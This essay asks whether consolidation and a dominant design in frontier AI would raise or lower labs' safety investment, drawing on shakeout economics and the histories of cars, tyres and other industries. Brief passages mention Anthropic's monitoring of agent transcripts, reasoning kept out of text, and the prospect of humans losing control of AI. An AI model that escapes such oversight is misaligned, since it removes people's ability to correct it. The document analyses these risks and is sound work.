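# How industry shakeouts and dominant designs could change safety investment in frontier AI

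## Shakeouts, dominant designs and safety investment: the basic ideas

An industry shakeout is a sharp and lasting fall in the number of firms that make a product while the industry's total output keeps growing. Shakeouts have occurred among makers of typewriters, cars, televisions and penicillin, among other goods. Some economists link them to the arrival of a dominant design, the product architecture that most producers adopt and buyers come to expect. Frontier AI, the business of building the most capable AI models, is a young and expensive industry that may follow the same course. If it does, the remaining companies will probably be larger than today's and have fewer rivals. It is an open question whether they would then take more or less care over the harm their models can do, and economic theory alone does not settle it.

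### From many producers to a few

A new industry usually begins with many small firms and little agreement about what the product should look like. Economists say a firm enters an industry when it starts production and exits when it stops, whether because it has failed, sold itself or withdrawn to do something else. In the early years entries outnumber exits, and the newcomers bring rival designs, since nobody yet knows which version buyers will prefer or which will be cheapest to build. Later, exits outnumber entries. Jovanovic and Tse (2006), in *Creative Destruction in Industries*, say that most industries go through a shakeout. It usually starts in the year when the number of producers peaks, and it ends when the number steadies at a lower level.

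An industry can go through a shakeout while it is still growing. Hünermund, Schmidt-Dengler and Takahashi (2014), in *Entry and Shakeout in Dynamic Oligopoly*, point out that output often rises and prices often fall throughout the cycle, so shrinking demand cannot by itself explain the exits. The surviving firms and a few late entrants more than replace the lost capacity. Researchers disagree about why so many producers leave, and the proposed causes include economies of scale, technical change and mergers.

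American car making is the standard example of a shakeout. Beraja and Buera (2025), in *The Life-cycle of Concentrated Industries*, find two decades of intense entry, then a shakeout, then concentration around the Second World War. The result was an oligopoly, a market supplied by a few firms, each large enough to affect the others. Fragmentation is the opposite process, in which an industry divides among more firms. Beraja and Buera also distinguish competition in the market, where firms compete on price and output, from competition for the market, where firms spend on innovation in the hope of a star product or a much cheaper process that will win them most of the buyers. Young industries tend towards competition for the market. Beraja and Buera find that American digital and AI industries are still early in the cycle, though their data cover a far wider set of companies than the frontier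 labs.

Mobile phones are a more familiar example of a dominant design. In the mid-2000s, shoppers could choose among phones that flipped or slid open, had full keyboards, or needed a stylus. A few years after Apple launched the iPhone in 2007, nearly every maker was selling flat touchscreen phones that ran downloadable apps. Palm and Nokia sold their phone businesses, and BlackBerry stopped making its own handsets, while smartphone sales grew rapidly. New makers, many of them Chinese, entered in the same years, so the episode is a better example of convergence and exit than of a shakeout. A design is dominant because it is widely adopted, and it need not be the best technically or the safest.

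### What a frontier lab does, and what counts as safety investment

A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Its work depends on compute, the processing power of large numbers of specialised chips. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) divides a lab's use of compute into three categories: running models for customers, capability research, which produces stronger models, and safety research, which makes those models less likely to cause harm. The same chips can do any of this work, so extra compute for safety must come from one of the other two uses. Taking it from customers reduces the lab's revenue, while taking it from capability research slows the lab's progress, which hurts the lab most when a rival is close behind.

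Safety investment covers all the money, staff, computing power and time that a lab spends on making its models less likely to cause harm. Alignment researchers look for ways to make a model pursue the aims its developers intend. Testers probe a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before release, and monitoring staff watch what it does in use. Engineers build safeguards, such as filters that block help with a weapon, and security teams try to stop thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model. Delaying a release also counts as investment, because a lab that holds back a finished model for another month of testing gives up sales and perhaps its lead, though it may spend very little in that month.

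The boundary of this category is unclear. Work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it safer and easier to sell, and Gan notes that legitimate safety research can advance capability. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) tried to define capability work in a way that could support limits on it. They concluded that no classification could track each activity's effect on progress. They chose to err on the side of counting work as capability research, because a company under such a limit would have a motive to relabel what it does. A lab has the same motive, though a weaker one, whenever it reports its safety effort to the public.

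### Four ways of measuring the effort

Money, staff, compute and time measure different things, and they can move in different directions. One advantage of compute is that outsiders can check it. Anthropic called it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three indicators for the whole industry, one of which is the allocation of compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that safety work took about 6 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development compute in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026.

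That figure is easy to misread. Anthropic itself cautions that safety research usually needs far less compute than training a frontier model, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). A company can therefore devote a low share of its compute to safety and still have a large safety staff. IT之家 also reports that Anthropic's systems flag about 100,000 transcripts of its AI agents' work each week for further review, and that about 50 of the most pressing go to human reviewers. Reviewing those 50 mostly takes people's attention, which a count of chips would miss. Spending can in principle combine all these inputs into one measure, but a safety payroll also grows when rivals bid up researchers' salaries, even if no more work gets done. The usual accounts also leave out the cost of a delayed launch.

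Safety investment can also grow in amount while its share of some total falls, so confusing the two can mislead. This safety share is meaningful only if the total is known. Gan's model starts from a hypothetical lab that gives 45 percent of its compute to customers, 50 percent to capability research and 5 percent to safety, so its safety share is 5 percent of all compute but about 9 percent of research compute. The lab's compute doubles every six months. If the safety share of all compute fell from 5 to 4 percent over that time, the lab would still be using 60 percent more compute for safety than before.

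Two well-known targets are also not directly comparable with Anthropic's 6 percent. Gan notes that OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote 20 percent of the compute it had then secured to alignment work over four years, and that Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The first target is a share of a fixed stock of compute, and the second is a share of a yearly budget in money.

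### Private reasons for safety and harm to others

Some safety spending pays for itself. A company whose chatbot insults customers or invents legal advice will lose business and may face a fine or a lawsuit. These are private reasons to invest, because the loss would fall on the company that could have prevented it.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models such reasons with one company that provides an AI model and several competing firms that build it into their services, such as travel agencies with AI chatbots. Each accident damages an agency's reputation or brings it penalties, and both the agencies and the provider can pay for extra safety training. Competition generally leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise the whole industry's profits, probably because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals,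 which benefits that agency but not the group. The provider, by contrast, may invest too little, because the fees it negotiates capture only part of the benefit its safety work creates. The model covers only lower-impact errors, not catastrophes, so it supports only the claim that rivalry can encourage care where customers or regulators notice failures and punish them.

But many harms are externalities. An externality is a cost or benefit of a firm's choice that falls on others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of sexual images made with an AI system without the consent of the person shown. The victim may never have dealt with the company that built the system. A lab that counts only its own gains and losses will spend less on preventing such harm than the interests of everyone concerned would justify. Externalities can also be good. If a lab publishes a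 method for catching deceptive models, its rivals' customers benefit, and the lab receives nothing for it.

Law can turn some external costs into private ones by making the company pay. But liability stops working once the damage exceeds what the company and its insurers can cover. A firm with $100 billion would pay at most $100 billion, whether its accident did $100 billion of damage or $5 trillion. Anthropic comes close to conceding this in its October 2026 share prospectus, which warns that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer and potentially of the whole insurance industry, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

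The gap between private and social incentives affects the speed of development as well as safety spending. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two profit-maximising firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed, while a safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises steadily. They argue that restraint would be easier to sustain if the firms counted any of society's losses as their own. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a companion paper by Gan, divides the motive to race into the preference for earlier profits, the externality of a hazard that others share, and the contest with rivals. A shakeout most directly affects the contest with rivals. A lone lab would face no such contest, but it would still prefer earlier profits and impose risks on everyone else.

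### What consolidation could change

Safety spending is the first outcome to explain, both in amount and as a share. Another is the publication norm, the shared expectation about which research findings firms make public, how fully and how soon. Practices range from releasing open weights, which lets others run and modify a trained model, to keeping even safety evidence private. The evaluation organisation METR encountered a case in between while preparing its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic let the evaluators see internal evidence but kept the right to redact it. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic's stated reason was that this evidence "could accelerate other AI developers".

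The third outcome is competitive pressure, the push a lab feels from its rivals to release sooner or spend less on caution. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a lab that delays a release for extra testing risks losing market share to a less careful competitor. If one lab cuts its testing, others may follow to keep up. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) stresses that in such a race to the bottom, every company can end up investing less in safety than it would like while their relative positions hardly change. Industry insiders who spoke to Mills for *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (2026) doubted that the race and the push for safety could be reconciled at all.

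Having fewer labs could make AI safer. With fewer rivals, each surviving lab should be less afraid of being overtaken during a pause. Survivors may also be richer, and large firms benefit from cost spreading because they can apply one research result to more units sold. A $10 million safety test costs a lab ten cents per unit if it sells 100 million units, and ten dollars per unit if it sells one million.

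But being able to pay for safety doesn't give a lab a reason to do so. Some of the current reasons come from outside the lab, and consolidation could weaken them. Customers who dislike a careless supplier need somewhere else to go, as do employees who object to what their company is doing. A regulator that can compare only two firms will find it harder to identify good practice than one that can compare ten, and it may hesitate to penalise a firm on which much of the economy depends. Competition also sometimes leads to more care, as with Tsoy's competing agencies. Having fewer labs doesn't guarantee less competitive pressure either, since two evenly matched labs may worry more about each other than a leader would about a scattered group of rivals.

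A common design also has both a benefit and a drawback. Researchers could apply one lab's safety findings to every lab's models, but different firms' products would rest on the same methods and so tend to share the same faults, a problem known as homogenisation.

Standard economics of the industry life cycle is of limited help here. Beraja and Buera, for instance, argue that governments can often wait and see before acting against concentration in innovative industries. They judge an industry in their model by its profits and household consumption and leave out harm to bystanders, so their advice may be a poor guide to safety even if it is right about prices.

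### What older industries can and cannot tell us

Three older industries offer evidence on the effects of these forces. Car making shows how much an established oligopoly chose to spend on protecting people. Only a few makers of large passenger aircraft remain, and they share a broadly common design. Semiconductor firms have long had to decide what to publish and what to keep secret in a field where each product generation builds on the last.

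The main limit of the comparison is that none of these industries made a product that could cause harm on the scale people fear from AI. A car crash kills a handful of people and an airliner crash may kill several hundred, while a faulty chip mostly costs money. Nolan reports that Anthropic's prospectus refers to "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. That estimate may be far too high, but nobody had reason to make a similar one for cars.

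The scale of accidents also affects how an industry learns. Car and aircraft makers improved partly because accidents were frequent enough to study and small enough to recover from. Investigators found causes, courts awarded damages, and manufacturers changed the next model. Gan treats the central danger from AI as "absorbing", a term from probability theory for a state that a system cannot leave. If humans lost control of AI, they might have no chance to correct the next model. The record of older industries can therefore show how firms respond to rivals, buyers and regulators when failures are visible and repeated, but it contains no example of firms preparing for a failure that would be irreversible the first time it happened.

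## Why most producers leave a new industry

Economists have three main technological explanations for shakeouts. The firms that leave may have made the wrong kind of product, failed to master a major invention, or been too small to profit from research. The implications for AI safety depend on which explanation is right. If labs disappear because they are tied to a losing design, the survivors' models will be alike and may share weaknesses. If labs disappear because they are small, the survivors will be those with the most to gain from research, and their models could still differ a good deal.

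### Convergence on one design

The management scholars William Abernathy and James Utterback argued in 1978 that a dominant design shifts firms' research from product innovation, which changes what the product is, to process innovation, which changes how they make it. Murmann and Frenken (2006) call this a central idea in writing on dominant designs. Researchers also expect the shift to affect market structure, meaning the number and size of the firms in an industry.

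In 1993 Utterback and Fernando Suárez used the idea of a dominant design to explain shakeouts. While rival designs compete, a firm that buys specialised machinery for one of them may find it useless a year later. Most firms therefore put off such investments, which leaves room for newcomers with a clever design and little capital. Eventually one design becomes the standard, though it need not be a breakthrough. Buenstorf and Klepper, in *Submarket Dynamics and Innovation*, compare it to the last piece of a puzzle.

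Once a dominant design emerges, a novel design is no longer a good reason to enter the industry. Buyers can compare similar products on price, and firms can safely invest in dedicated machinery. Companies that run factories well grow, while those that run them badly or have skills and equipment tied to a rejected design leave.

Utterback and Suárez traced this pattern in products including typewriters, cars, televisions, transistors and electronic calculators. According to AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Innovation, competition, and industry structure*, the number of firms stopped growing and began to fall when a dominant design emerged in almost every example. Integrated circuits were an exception, and the supercomputer industry was probably too young to judge. Utterback and Suárez also expected the surviving firms to become large and inflexible, until a new technology made their skills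 obsolete and the cycle began again.

### A major invention

*The Life-Cycle of a Competitive Industry* (Jovanovic and MacDonald, 1994) attributes shakeouts to an innovation shock, a major invention that raises the most efficient size of a firm. In its model, one invention creates the industry, and a later one improves production and attracts a burst of new firms hoping to use it. Firms that succeed can produce more at a lower cost, and their extra output pushes the price down until the unsuccessful firms could do just as well in another business. Each further success then drives out more of the unsuccessful firms.

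An industry's output can grow while its number of firms shrinks. For example, ten firms might each sell 100 units before an invention makes a firm's cost per unit lowest at 400 units. If lower prices then raise total sales from 1,000 to 1,600 units, four firms can supply the whole market.

Jovanovic and MacDonald applied the model to American car tyres. Buenstorf and Klepper counted 157 producers in the industry in 1917 and 278 at its peak in 1922. Only 122 were left by 1929, although output had kept growing, and 49 by 1950. Jovanovic and MacDonald found that car sales did not appear to explain the fall. They pointed instead to the Banbury mixer, a 1916 machine that mixes rubber with chemicals, and concluded that no other invention had raised the most efficient scale of production enough to cause another shakeout.

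The mixer looks like a weak candidate for the cause of the shakeout. If firms' survival had depended on their ability to innovate with it, tyre makers should have been patenting improvements to it in the early 1920s. Buenstorf and Klepper searched a list of 12,610 American tyre patents and found 17 that mentioned Banbury. Fernley Banbury, the mixer's inventor, held 15 of them. A wider search for patents on rubber mixing found 58. Tyre makers owned 16 of these, only six of which dated from before 1925. The company that sold the mixer also helped its customers fit it into their factories, so they had less need to do their own research.

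Patents can't show whether the mixer drove producers out, because a machine could make small factories uneconomic without anyone patenting anything. But the supplier sold the mixer in different sizes, and the leading tyre firms were by all accounts far bigger than efficient production required. Both facts make it hard to believe that the mixer alone removed more than half of the producers in seven years.

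### Cost spreading

In *Entry, Exit, Growth, and Innovation over the Product Life Cycle* (1996), the economist Steven Klepper proposed an explanation that requires neither a standard design nor a great invention. It starts from the fact that firms differ in their ability to innovate and that large firms gain more from an innovation because they spread its cost over more units. If a process improvement costs $500 and saves $1 a unit, a maker of 1,000 units saves $1,000 and comes out $500 ahead. A maker of 100 units would save only $100 and lose $400, so it is right to forgo the improvement even if its engineers are just as good.

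Real firms choose how much research to do as well as whether to do it. Let q be a firm's output, r its research spending and s(r) the saving per unit which that spending achieves. The firm gains q × s(r) − r. Research has diminishing returns, so each extra dollar cuts the unit cost by less than the dollar before. The firm should keep spending until the last dollar only just pays for itself, which happens when

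q × s′(r) = 1,

where s′(r) is the extra saving per unit from one more dollar of research. A firm with a larger q can tolerate a smaller s′(r), so it goes on spending for longer.

A firm's size can greatly affect how much it gains from cost-cutting research. If the saving per unit in dollars is one tenth of the square root of research spending, a firm making 1,000 units maximizes its profit by spending $2,500, which cuts its unit cost by $5. A firm making 100 units does so by spending $25, which cuts its unit cost by 50 cents. After paying for the research, the larger firm gains $2.50 per unit and the smaller one 25 cents. The ratio depends on the formula, but with any diminishing returns of this kind, the larger firm does more research and ends up with lower costs.

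In Buenstorf and Klepper's version of the model, a shakeout develops over time. Firms enter as long as the price is high enough for them to make a profit. Growing is expensive, because a firm has to win customers and absorb new staff and equipment, so latecomers can't quickly match the size of early entrants. The early firms do more research, earn more per unit and expand, and the price falls. Eventually even the most capable newcomer could not make a profit, so entry stops. The price keeps falling towards the survivors' costs, and the smallest and least innovative firms leave, a few at a time.

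Large firms in the model stay ahead even though it assumes that rivals can copy every improvement for free after one period, because they make new improvements each period and profit from them before rivals catch up. Their whole advantage comes from research, since the model also assumes that production cost per unit stays the same however much a firm makes. The advantage would shrink if a small firm could license its improvement to the rest of the industry, because it would then be paid for savings on units that other firms made.

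### Four industries and their survivors

Klepper and Simons (1997), in *Technological Extinctions of Industrial Firms*, compared the three explanations using American makers of cars, tyres, televisions and penicillin. They followed the firms and their innovations from when each product was first sold commercially. All four industries had prolonged shakeouts. Klepper's *Entry and Entrants in Innovative New Industries* gives counts for three of them: car makers fell from a peak of 272 to 9, tyre makers from 278 to 43, and television makers from 105 to 21. By 1930 Ford, General Motors and Chrysler had more than 80 percent of the car market.

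Early entrants did far better than late ones. Klepper counts 11 eventual industry leaders among the 105 firms that began making tyres between 1901 and 1911, but only 5 among the 406 that entered between 1912 and 1925. In televisions, 7 of the 72 firms that entered from 1946 to 1948 became leaders, compared with 1 of the 84 that entered in the next nine years. Buenstorf and Klepper report that tyre makers that entered before 1917 lasted 13 years on average, while those that entered between 1917 and 1922 lasted 7.

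The leaders also did most of the innovating. Klepper lists 24 major innovations in American televisions between 1946 and 1979. The only firms he credits outside the leading group are CBS, with one, and Advent, with half of one. Of the 530 firms that entered tyre making by 1930, only 75 ever held a patent on tyres. The five largest firms held almost 78 percent of tyre makers' patents.

These figures fit cost spreading, but early entry may not have caused the success. Many television leaders had been radio producers, and Klepper found that size and experience in radio predicted both which radio producers entered television and how long they survived there. Some early entrants may simply have been better firms. Later arrivals also displaced several of the first leaders in cars and semiconductors. Many of these newcomers were spinoffs, companies founded by former employees of existing producers.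 Klepper argues that good firms attract employees with good ideas, some of whom leave when their managers fail to see an idea's value. A spinoff starts small but brings much of what an established firm has learned.

Klepper and Simons concluded that neither particular inventions nor dominant designs had triggered the four shakeouts. They saw a gradual process in which innovation helped some early firms become increasingly dominant. AcaWiki's summary of the study, *Technological extinctions of industrial firms*, lists some of the reasons. Individual inventions rarely stood out from overall technical progress. In cars and tyres, product innovation began to decline at about the start of the shakeout, as Abernathy and Utterback would expect, but in televisions and penicillin it increased after the shakeout began.

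The results did not fully fit Klepper's 1996 model either, which predicts that firms will devote more effort to process innovation over time. In televisions and penicillin, process innovation was greatest at the beginning and then declined. According to AcaWiki, Klepper and Simons acknowledged that none of the theories predicted everything. They found support for the general idea that research favours large firms, provided that research includes improvements to the product as well as to its manufacture. Their evidence came from four industries in one country, which can hardly support a bolder conclusion.

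### The case for dominant designs

Supporters of the dominant-design explanation also have statistical evidence. In *Dominant designs and the survival of firms* (1995), Suárez and Utterback studied six industries using survival analysis, which estimates how likely a firm is to leave in a given year if it has lasted until then. They found that the emergence of a dominant design had a strong and significant effect on firms' survival. They later studied hard-disk makers with Clayton Christensen. According to AcaWiki's *Strategies for survival in fast-changing industries*, the three set out to show that survival depended mainly on managers' choices, and one of their main hypotheses was that firms adopting the dominant design were less likely to leave.

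Much of the argument is about dates. According to AcaWiki, Klepper and Simons rejected some of the designs that Utterback and Suárez had called dominant and thought that others had come at the wrong time to explain the exits. Early tyres, for example, contained cotton fabric with crossed threads, which rubbed together and overheated. The cord tyre, introduced in the United States in 1910, had strong parallel threads and lasted much longer. It made up 10 percent of sales in 1917, about 48 percent of production in 1922 and nearly all sales by 1925. A wider, low-pressure version, the balloon tyre, appeared in 1923. The number of tyre makers peaked in 1922, so the dominant design came either twelve years before the shakeout or up to three years after it began, depending on the date chosen.

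Buenstorf and Klepper took the balloon tyre of 1923 as the most obvious candidate for a dominant design, and found that the expected shift from product to production research had come too early to fit the theory. Tyre makers' patents on processes and machinery had been rising since 1910 and had overtaken their product patents by 1915, so the makers had not waited for a settled design before working on production. But Buenstorf and Klepper chose the balloon tyre themselves, and AcaWiki's account of the original theory does not include tyres among its industries, so a defender of the theory could reply that they tested the wrong product.

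Their own figures also suggest that design mattered a great deal to individual firms. Of 162 tyre makers in a trade listing of October 1920, 122 made cord tyres. Those firms were 52 percent less likely to leave in any later year than firms that made only fabric tyres. Size also helped, but mainly among cord makers, where the largest firms had an exit rate 43 percent lower than the smallest. Even the smallest cord makers seem to have been less likely to leave than the largest makers of fabric tyres. This suggests that being large did not make up for having the wrong product, though the sample is too small for much confidence in that comparison.

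The two sides have partly answered different questions. Suárez and Utterback asked whether the dominant design affects a firm's chances of survival, and it evidently does. Klepper and Simons asked what makes the number of firms start falling, and a dominant design seems to be neither necessary nor sufficient for that. Argyres, Bigelow and Nickerson offer a way to connect the two in *Dominant designs, innovation shocks, and the follower's dilemma*. They argue that exits often rise long before a design becomes dominant, and that a key cause is a single product with unexpectedly high demand. They also call this an innovation shock, but Jovanovic and MacDonald's shock is an invention that raises efficient scale.

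Ford's Model T is a plausible example. It went on sale in 1908, and the number of American car makers began to fall the next year. Jovanovic and Tse mention the assembly line as a probable cause of the large fall in their number. But Ford started its moving assembly line only in 1913, so the line could have deepened the shakeout without starting it.

### Overcrowding and worn-out equipment

Some exits may have little to do with design or research. A run of good results can attract too many newcomers, who learn only by experience whether they are good at the business. A wave of exits follows when the less able ones give up. The American tyre industry certainly had a wave of entry, with 249 firms joining between 1917 and 1922. More than 56 percent of them lasted less than five years.

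Buenstorf and Klepper studied 87 tyre firms that entered the industry after 1917 and found that those making cord tyres were 40 percent less likely to leave in a given year. This counts against explanations that leave out technology, such as overcrowding alone, which would give cord makers no survival advantage. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a well-run company would be more likely both to adopt the better tyre and to survive for other reasons.

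Jovanovic and Tse offer another explanation, that firms leave when their equipment needs replacing. A company that has paid for a factory may keep running it even if it would rather be in another business. Once the factory is out of date, the company has to pay for a new one or stop. Many firms in a new industry buy their first equipment at about the same time, so they face this decision together. Faster technical progress makes equipment obsolete sooner, so it should bring the shakeout forward. Jovanovic and Tse found such a pattern among eight products, including penicillin, televisions and zips, with shakeouts coming earlier where prices had fallen faster.

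Eight products is a small sample, but Jovanovic and Tse also found direct evidence among airlines. In the United States, planes averaged 17 years old at airlines that were leaving the industry and 10.4 years old at those that stayed. Old planes could be as much a symptom of failure as a cause, since an airline in trouble can't afford new ones. The theory is better at explaining when firms leave than which firms leave. It is also compatible with cost spreading, because the firms least willing to pay for new equipment may be those too small to compete.

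### Industries that delayed or avoided a shakeout

A firm can spread the cost of research only across products that the research can improve. Economists call a part of an industry a submarket if it has its own buyers and needs its own technical knowledge. A firm that leads in one submarket gains little from its size when it competes in another, so dozens of producers can coexist as long as each is strong in at least one.

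This seems to be why the number of American laser makers grew for 35 years. A carbon dioxide laser emits infrared light that can cut metal, while a helium-neon laser emits a red beam that can read barcodes, and a cheaper way of making one didn't make the other cheaper. In the late 1980s, engineers found a practical way to power solid-state lasers, which are built around a crystal, with small semiconductor lasers instead of lamps. The new machines became cheaper, and extra optical parts let them produce many of the colours that had required other kinds of laser. Research on solid-state lasers could now earn returns from a much larger market, and their makers began to take customers from the makers of other lasers. Buenstorf and Klepper report that the shakeout that followed removed about half of the producers in ten years.

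The industry that makes turboprop engines, in which a gas turbine drives a propeller, avoided a shakeout for decades. Its customers are aircraft makers, whose needs differ widely. An engine for a small commuter plane is far too weak for a military transport, and an aircraft maker that has designed a plane around one engine can't easily switch to another. Selling the most engines overall therefore gives a company only a limited advantage in winning a contract for a different class of aircraft.

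New submarkets can also hide a shakeout that has already begun. *Explaining the Shakeout Process* (Tong, 2007) models an industry whose submarkets open slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few remain to be opened. Each submarket attracts its own entrants, and some time later an innovation forces them to make a large investment in quality or leave. Not all of them can invest profitably. While new submarkets are opening quickly, the firms entering them outnumber those leaving older ones, so the total number of firms keeps rising. It starts to fall when the openings slow down. Tong developed the model partly to explain why so many firms enter and leave an industry at the same time, which is puzzling if they all compete in one market. He applied it to the American tyre industry.

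A submarket can grow into the main market as well as disappear into it. According to Buenstorf and Klepper, the cord tyre caused both a rush of firms into the tyre industry and much of the shakeout. It began as a specialised product, mostly for trucks and other large vehicles. In 1917 only ten firms made it, and nobody could be sure that ordinary drivers would ever pay the higher price. Some established producers held back, which gave newcomers an opening, and 31 firms made only cord tyres by October 1922. When the cord tyre took over the whole market, the biggest companies gained most from improving it, and many of the newcomers soon left.

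### Recognising a shakeout while it happens

All of the main explanations imply that late entrants will do badly, so failed start-ups don't show which explanation is right. Large firms with an unusual product and small firms with a standard one are more informative. If convergence on a design is driving the exits, these large firms should struggle and the small ones should have a fair chance of surviving. If cost spreading is the main cause, the small firms should leave first despite their standard products.

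Research spending can also help distinguish the two explanations. Under the dominant-design theory, firms shift their effort from new kinds of product to cheaper production around the time the number of producers peaks, and newcomers with radically different products stop finding investors and buyers. Cost spreading requires no such change. If it is the cause, research should be even more concentrated than sales and become more so as the leaders grow. In the 1920s the five leading tyre makers had about 66 percent of the market and 81 percent of the patents held by tyre firms.

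An innovation shock should be easier to date because it starts with a particular invention, followed by a rush of firms trying to use it and then exits among those that could not. The most efficient size of firm should jump, and the number of firms should stop falling once the successful ones can supply the market. A decline that lasts decades without another major invention fits cost spreading better. If old equipment is the cause, firms should leave when they need to pay for the next generation of machines, and those that leave should have older equipment than those that stay.

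The advantage of size also depends on how widely a research result applies. If an improvement made for one group of customers soon benefits the others, the industry is close to a single market and size will matter a lot. Specialists can survive beside much larger companies if each group needs its own research, though the laser makers' experience suggests they may not be safe forever. The total number of firms is a poor guide because it can keep rising while producers are already leaving the older submarkets.

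Even with hindsight, historians of the tyre industry disagree about when the winning design became dominant. To test these explanations on an industry that is still changing, researchers would need to define a common design in advance and record each firm's entry date, size, research spending and choice of technology before it is clear who will survive. Otherwise, they could too easily pick some convergence or invention afterwards and date it to just before the exits began.

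## How far frontier AI has converged and consolidated

A common design and a small number of firms often go together, but an industry can have one without the other. Frontier AI has largely settled on one broad design, yet more labs are close behind the leader now than in 2024. The exception is the hardest technical work, where three labs are clearly ahead.

### The recipe most labs share

Nearly every well-known language model uses a transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers. In each layer, a step called attention adds information from earlier tokens to the current one, giving more weight to the most relevant ones. The last layer produces a probability for every token that could come next. The model selects one, adds it to the text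 and repeats the process.

Training has two main stages. In pre-training, developers run trillions of tokens of text and code through the network and adjust its weights until it predicts the next token well. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems with checkable answers, such as math and programming problems, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Models trained this way write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. In September 2024, OpenAI's o1 model showed how well this works, and the Chinese lab DeepSeek published a detailed method four months later.

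Many of the largest models are also mixtures of experts. Their layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek's V3 model has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion, or about 5.5 percent, for each token, so it costs much less to run than an ordinary network of the same size. Google's Gemini 2.5 is also a mixture of experts, according to its technical report, as is Moonshot's more recent Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus* (Souissi, 2026).

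Labs increasingly sell these models as agents, which a program runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as running code, receives the result and chooses the next action. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) now includes a benchmark in its main index in which agents must change real software. An agent passes only if the software's maintainers would accept its change.

### What still varies

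Differences in design are easiest to see among open-weights models, because their developers usually publish the architecture. The figures below come from the developers' technical reports and model descriptions.

| Model | Developer and date | Total weights | Weights used per token | How the model connects distant parts of a text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek, December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | Attention with a compressed memory |
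| MiniMax-M1 | MiniMax, June 2025 | 456 billion | 46 billion | Cheaper "linear" attention in seven of every eight layers |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot, July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | Attention with a compressed memory |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI, August 2025 | 117 billion | 5 billion | Attention limited to nearby text in half of the layers |
| Granite 4.0 H Small | IBM, October 2025 | 32 billion | 9 billion | Nine state-space layers for each attention layer |
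| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Alibaba, February 2026 | 397 billion | 17 billion | Linear attention in three of every four layers |

All six models are mixtures of experts, but the share of weights they use for each token ranges from about 3 to 28 percent. They differ most in how they handle attention. Standard attention compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling a text's length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Developers disagree about how many of these comparisons a model can skip.

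Less is known about the most capable models. OpenAI kept GPT-4's size and architecture secret in 2023, and the leading closed labs have seldom disclosed such details since. The evidence that their models have converged comes from open models, a few statements like Google's, and how similar the products are to use. But the products have different strengths. Artificial Analysis ran nine tests in October 2026, and five labs each had a model that came first in at least one.

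### Challengers to the common design

State-space layers have probably made the most progress. A state-space layer keeps a running summary of fixed size and updates it with each new token, rather than looking back at every earlier token, so doubling the text only doubles the work. Linear attention works in a similar way. The summary can lose details, such as one name in a long contract, so developers usually build hybrids that keep some ordinary attention layers. MiniMax returned to full attention in its M2 model after finding that its hybrid design did worse at multi-step reasoning, while Alibaba moved from full attention to a hybrid. Hybrids still go through pre-training and reinforcement learning, so they look more like a revision of the common design than a replacement for it.

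Diffusion language models start with a passage of masked or scrambled tokens and improve many positions at once over several rounds, instead of writing one token at a time. This can make them very fast. Inception's Mercury 2, a diffusion model, produced 939 tokens a second in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price*, more than twice the rate of the next-fastest model, but it was not among the four models listed as most intelligent. Cord tyres also began in a niche before they took over the market, so a specialised start doesn't rule out diffusion models doing the same.

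World models predict how an environment will change, often in response to an action. Yann LeCun left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist to found a company that will work on real-world reasoning (Axios, *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall*). OpenAI seems to be betting on general-purpose models instead. It disbanded its robotics team in November 2026 and moved the researchers to other teams as its general models started running robots (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*).

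A more radical proposal is to let models reason without words. Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, fed a network's internal numbers back to it as its next input, so that part of its reasoning never became text. The method solved 97 percent of logic puzzles that needed planning, compared with 77.5 percent for a model that wrote out its reasoning. It did worse on school mathematics, solving 34 percent of problems compared with 43 percent. The experiments used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, so they are weak evidence of how the method would perform at the frontier.

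### Is it a dominant design?

Most producers seem to have adopted the overall recipe of a transformer, large-scale pre-training and reinforcement learning. Buyers' expectations have converged too. *AI大模型周榜* (IT之家, 2026) reports weekly results from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. Nine of the top ten models in the overall ranking in mid-November 2026 could take in a million tokens at once. Labs also quote their prices in the same unit, dollars per million tokens, so buyers can easily compare models on both input length and price.

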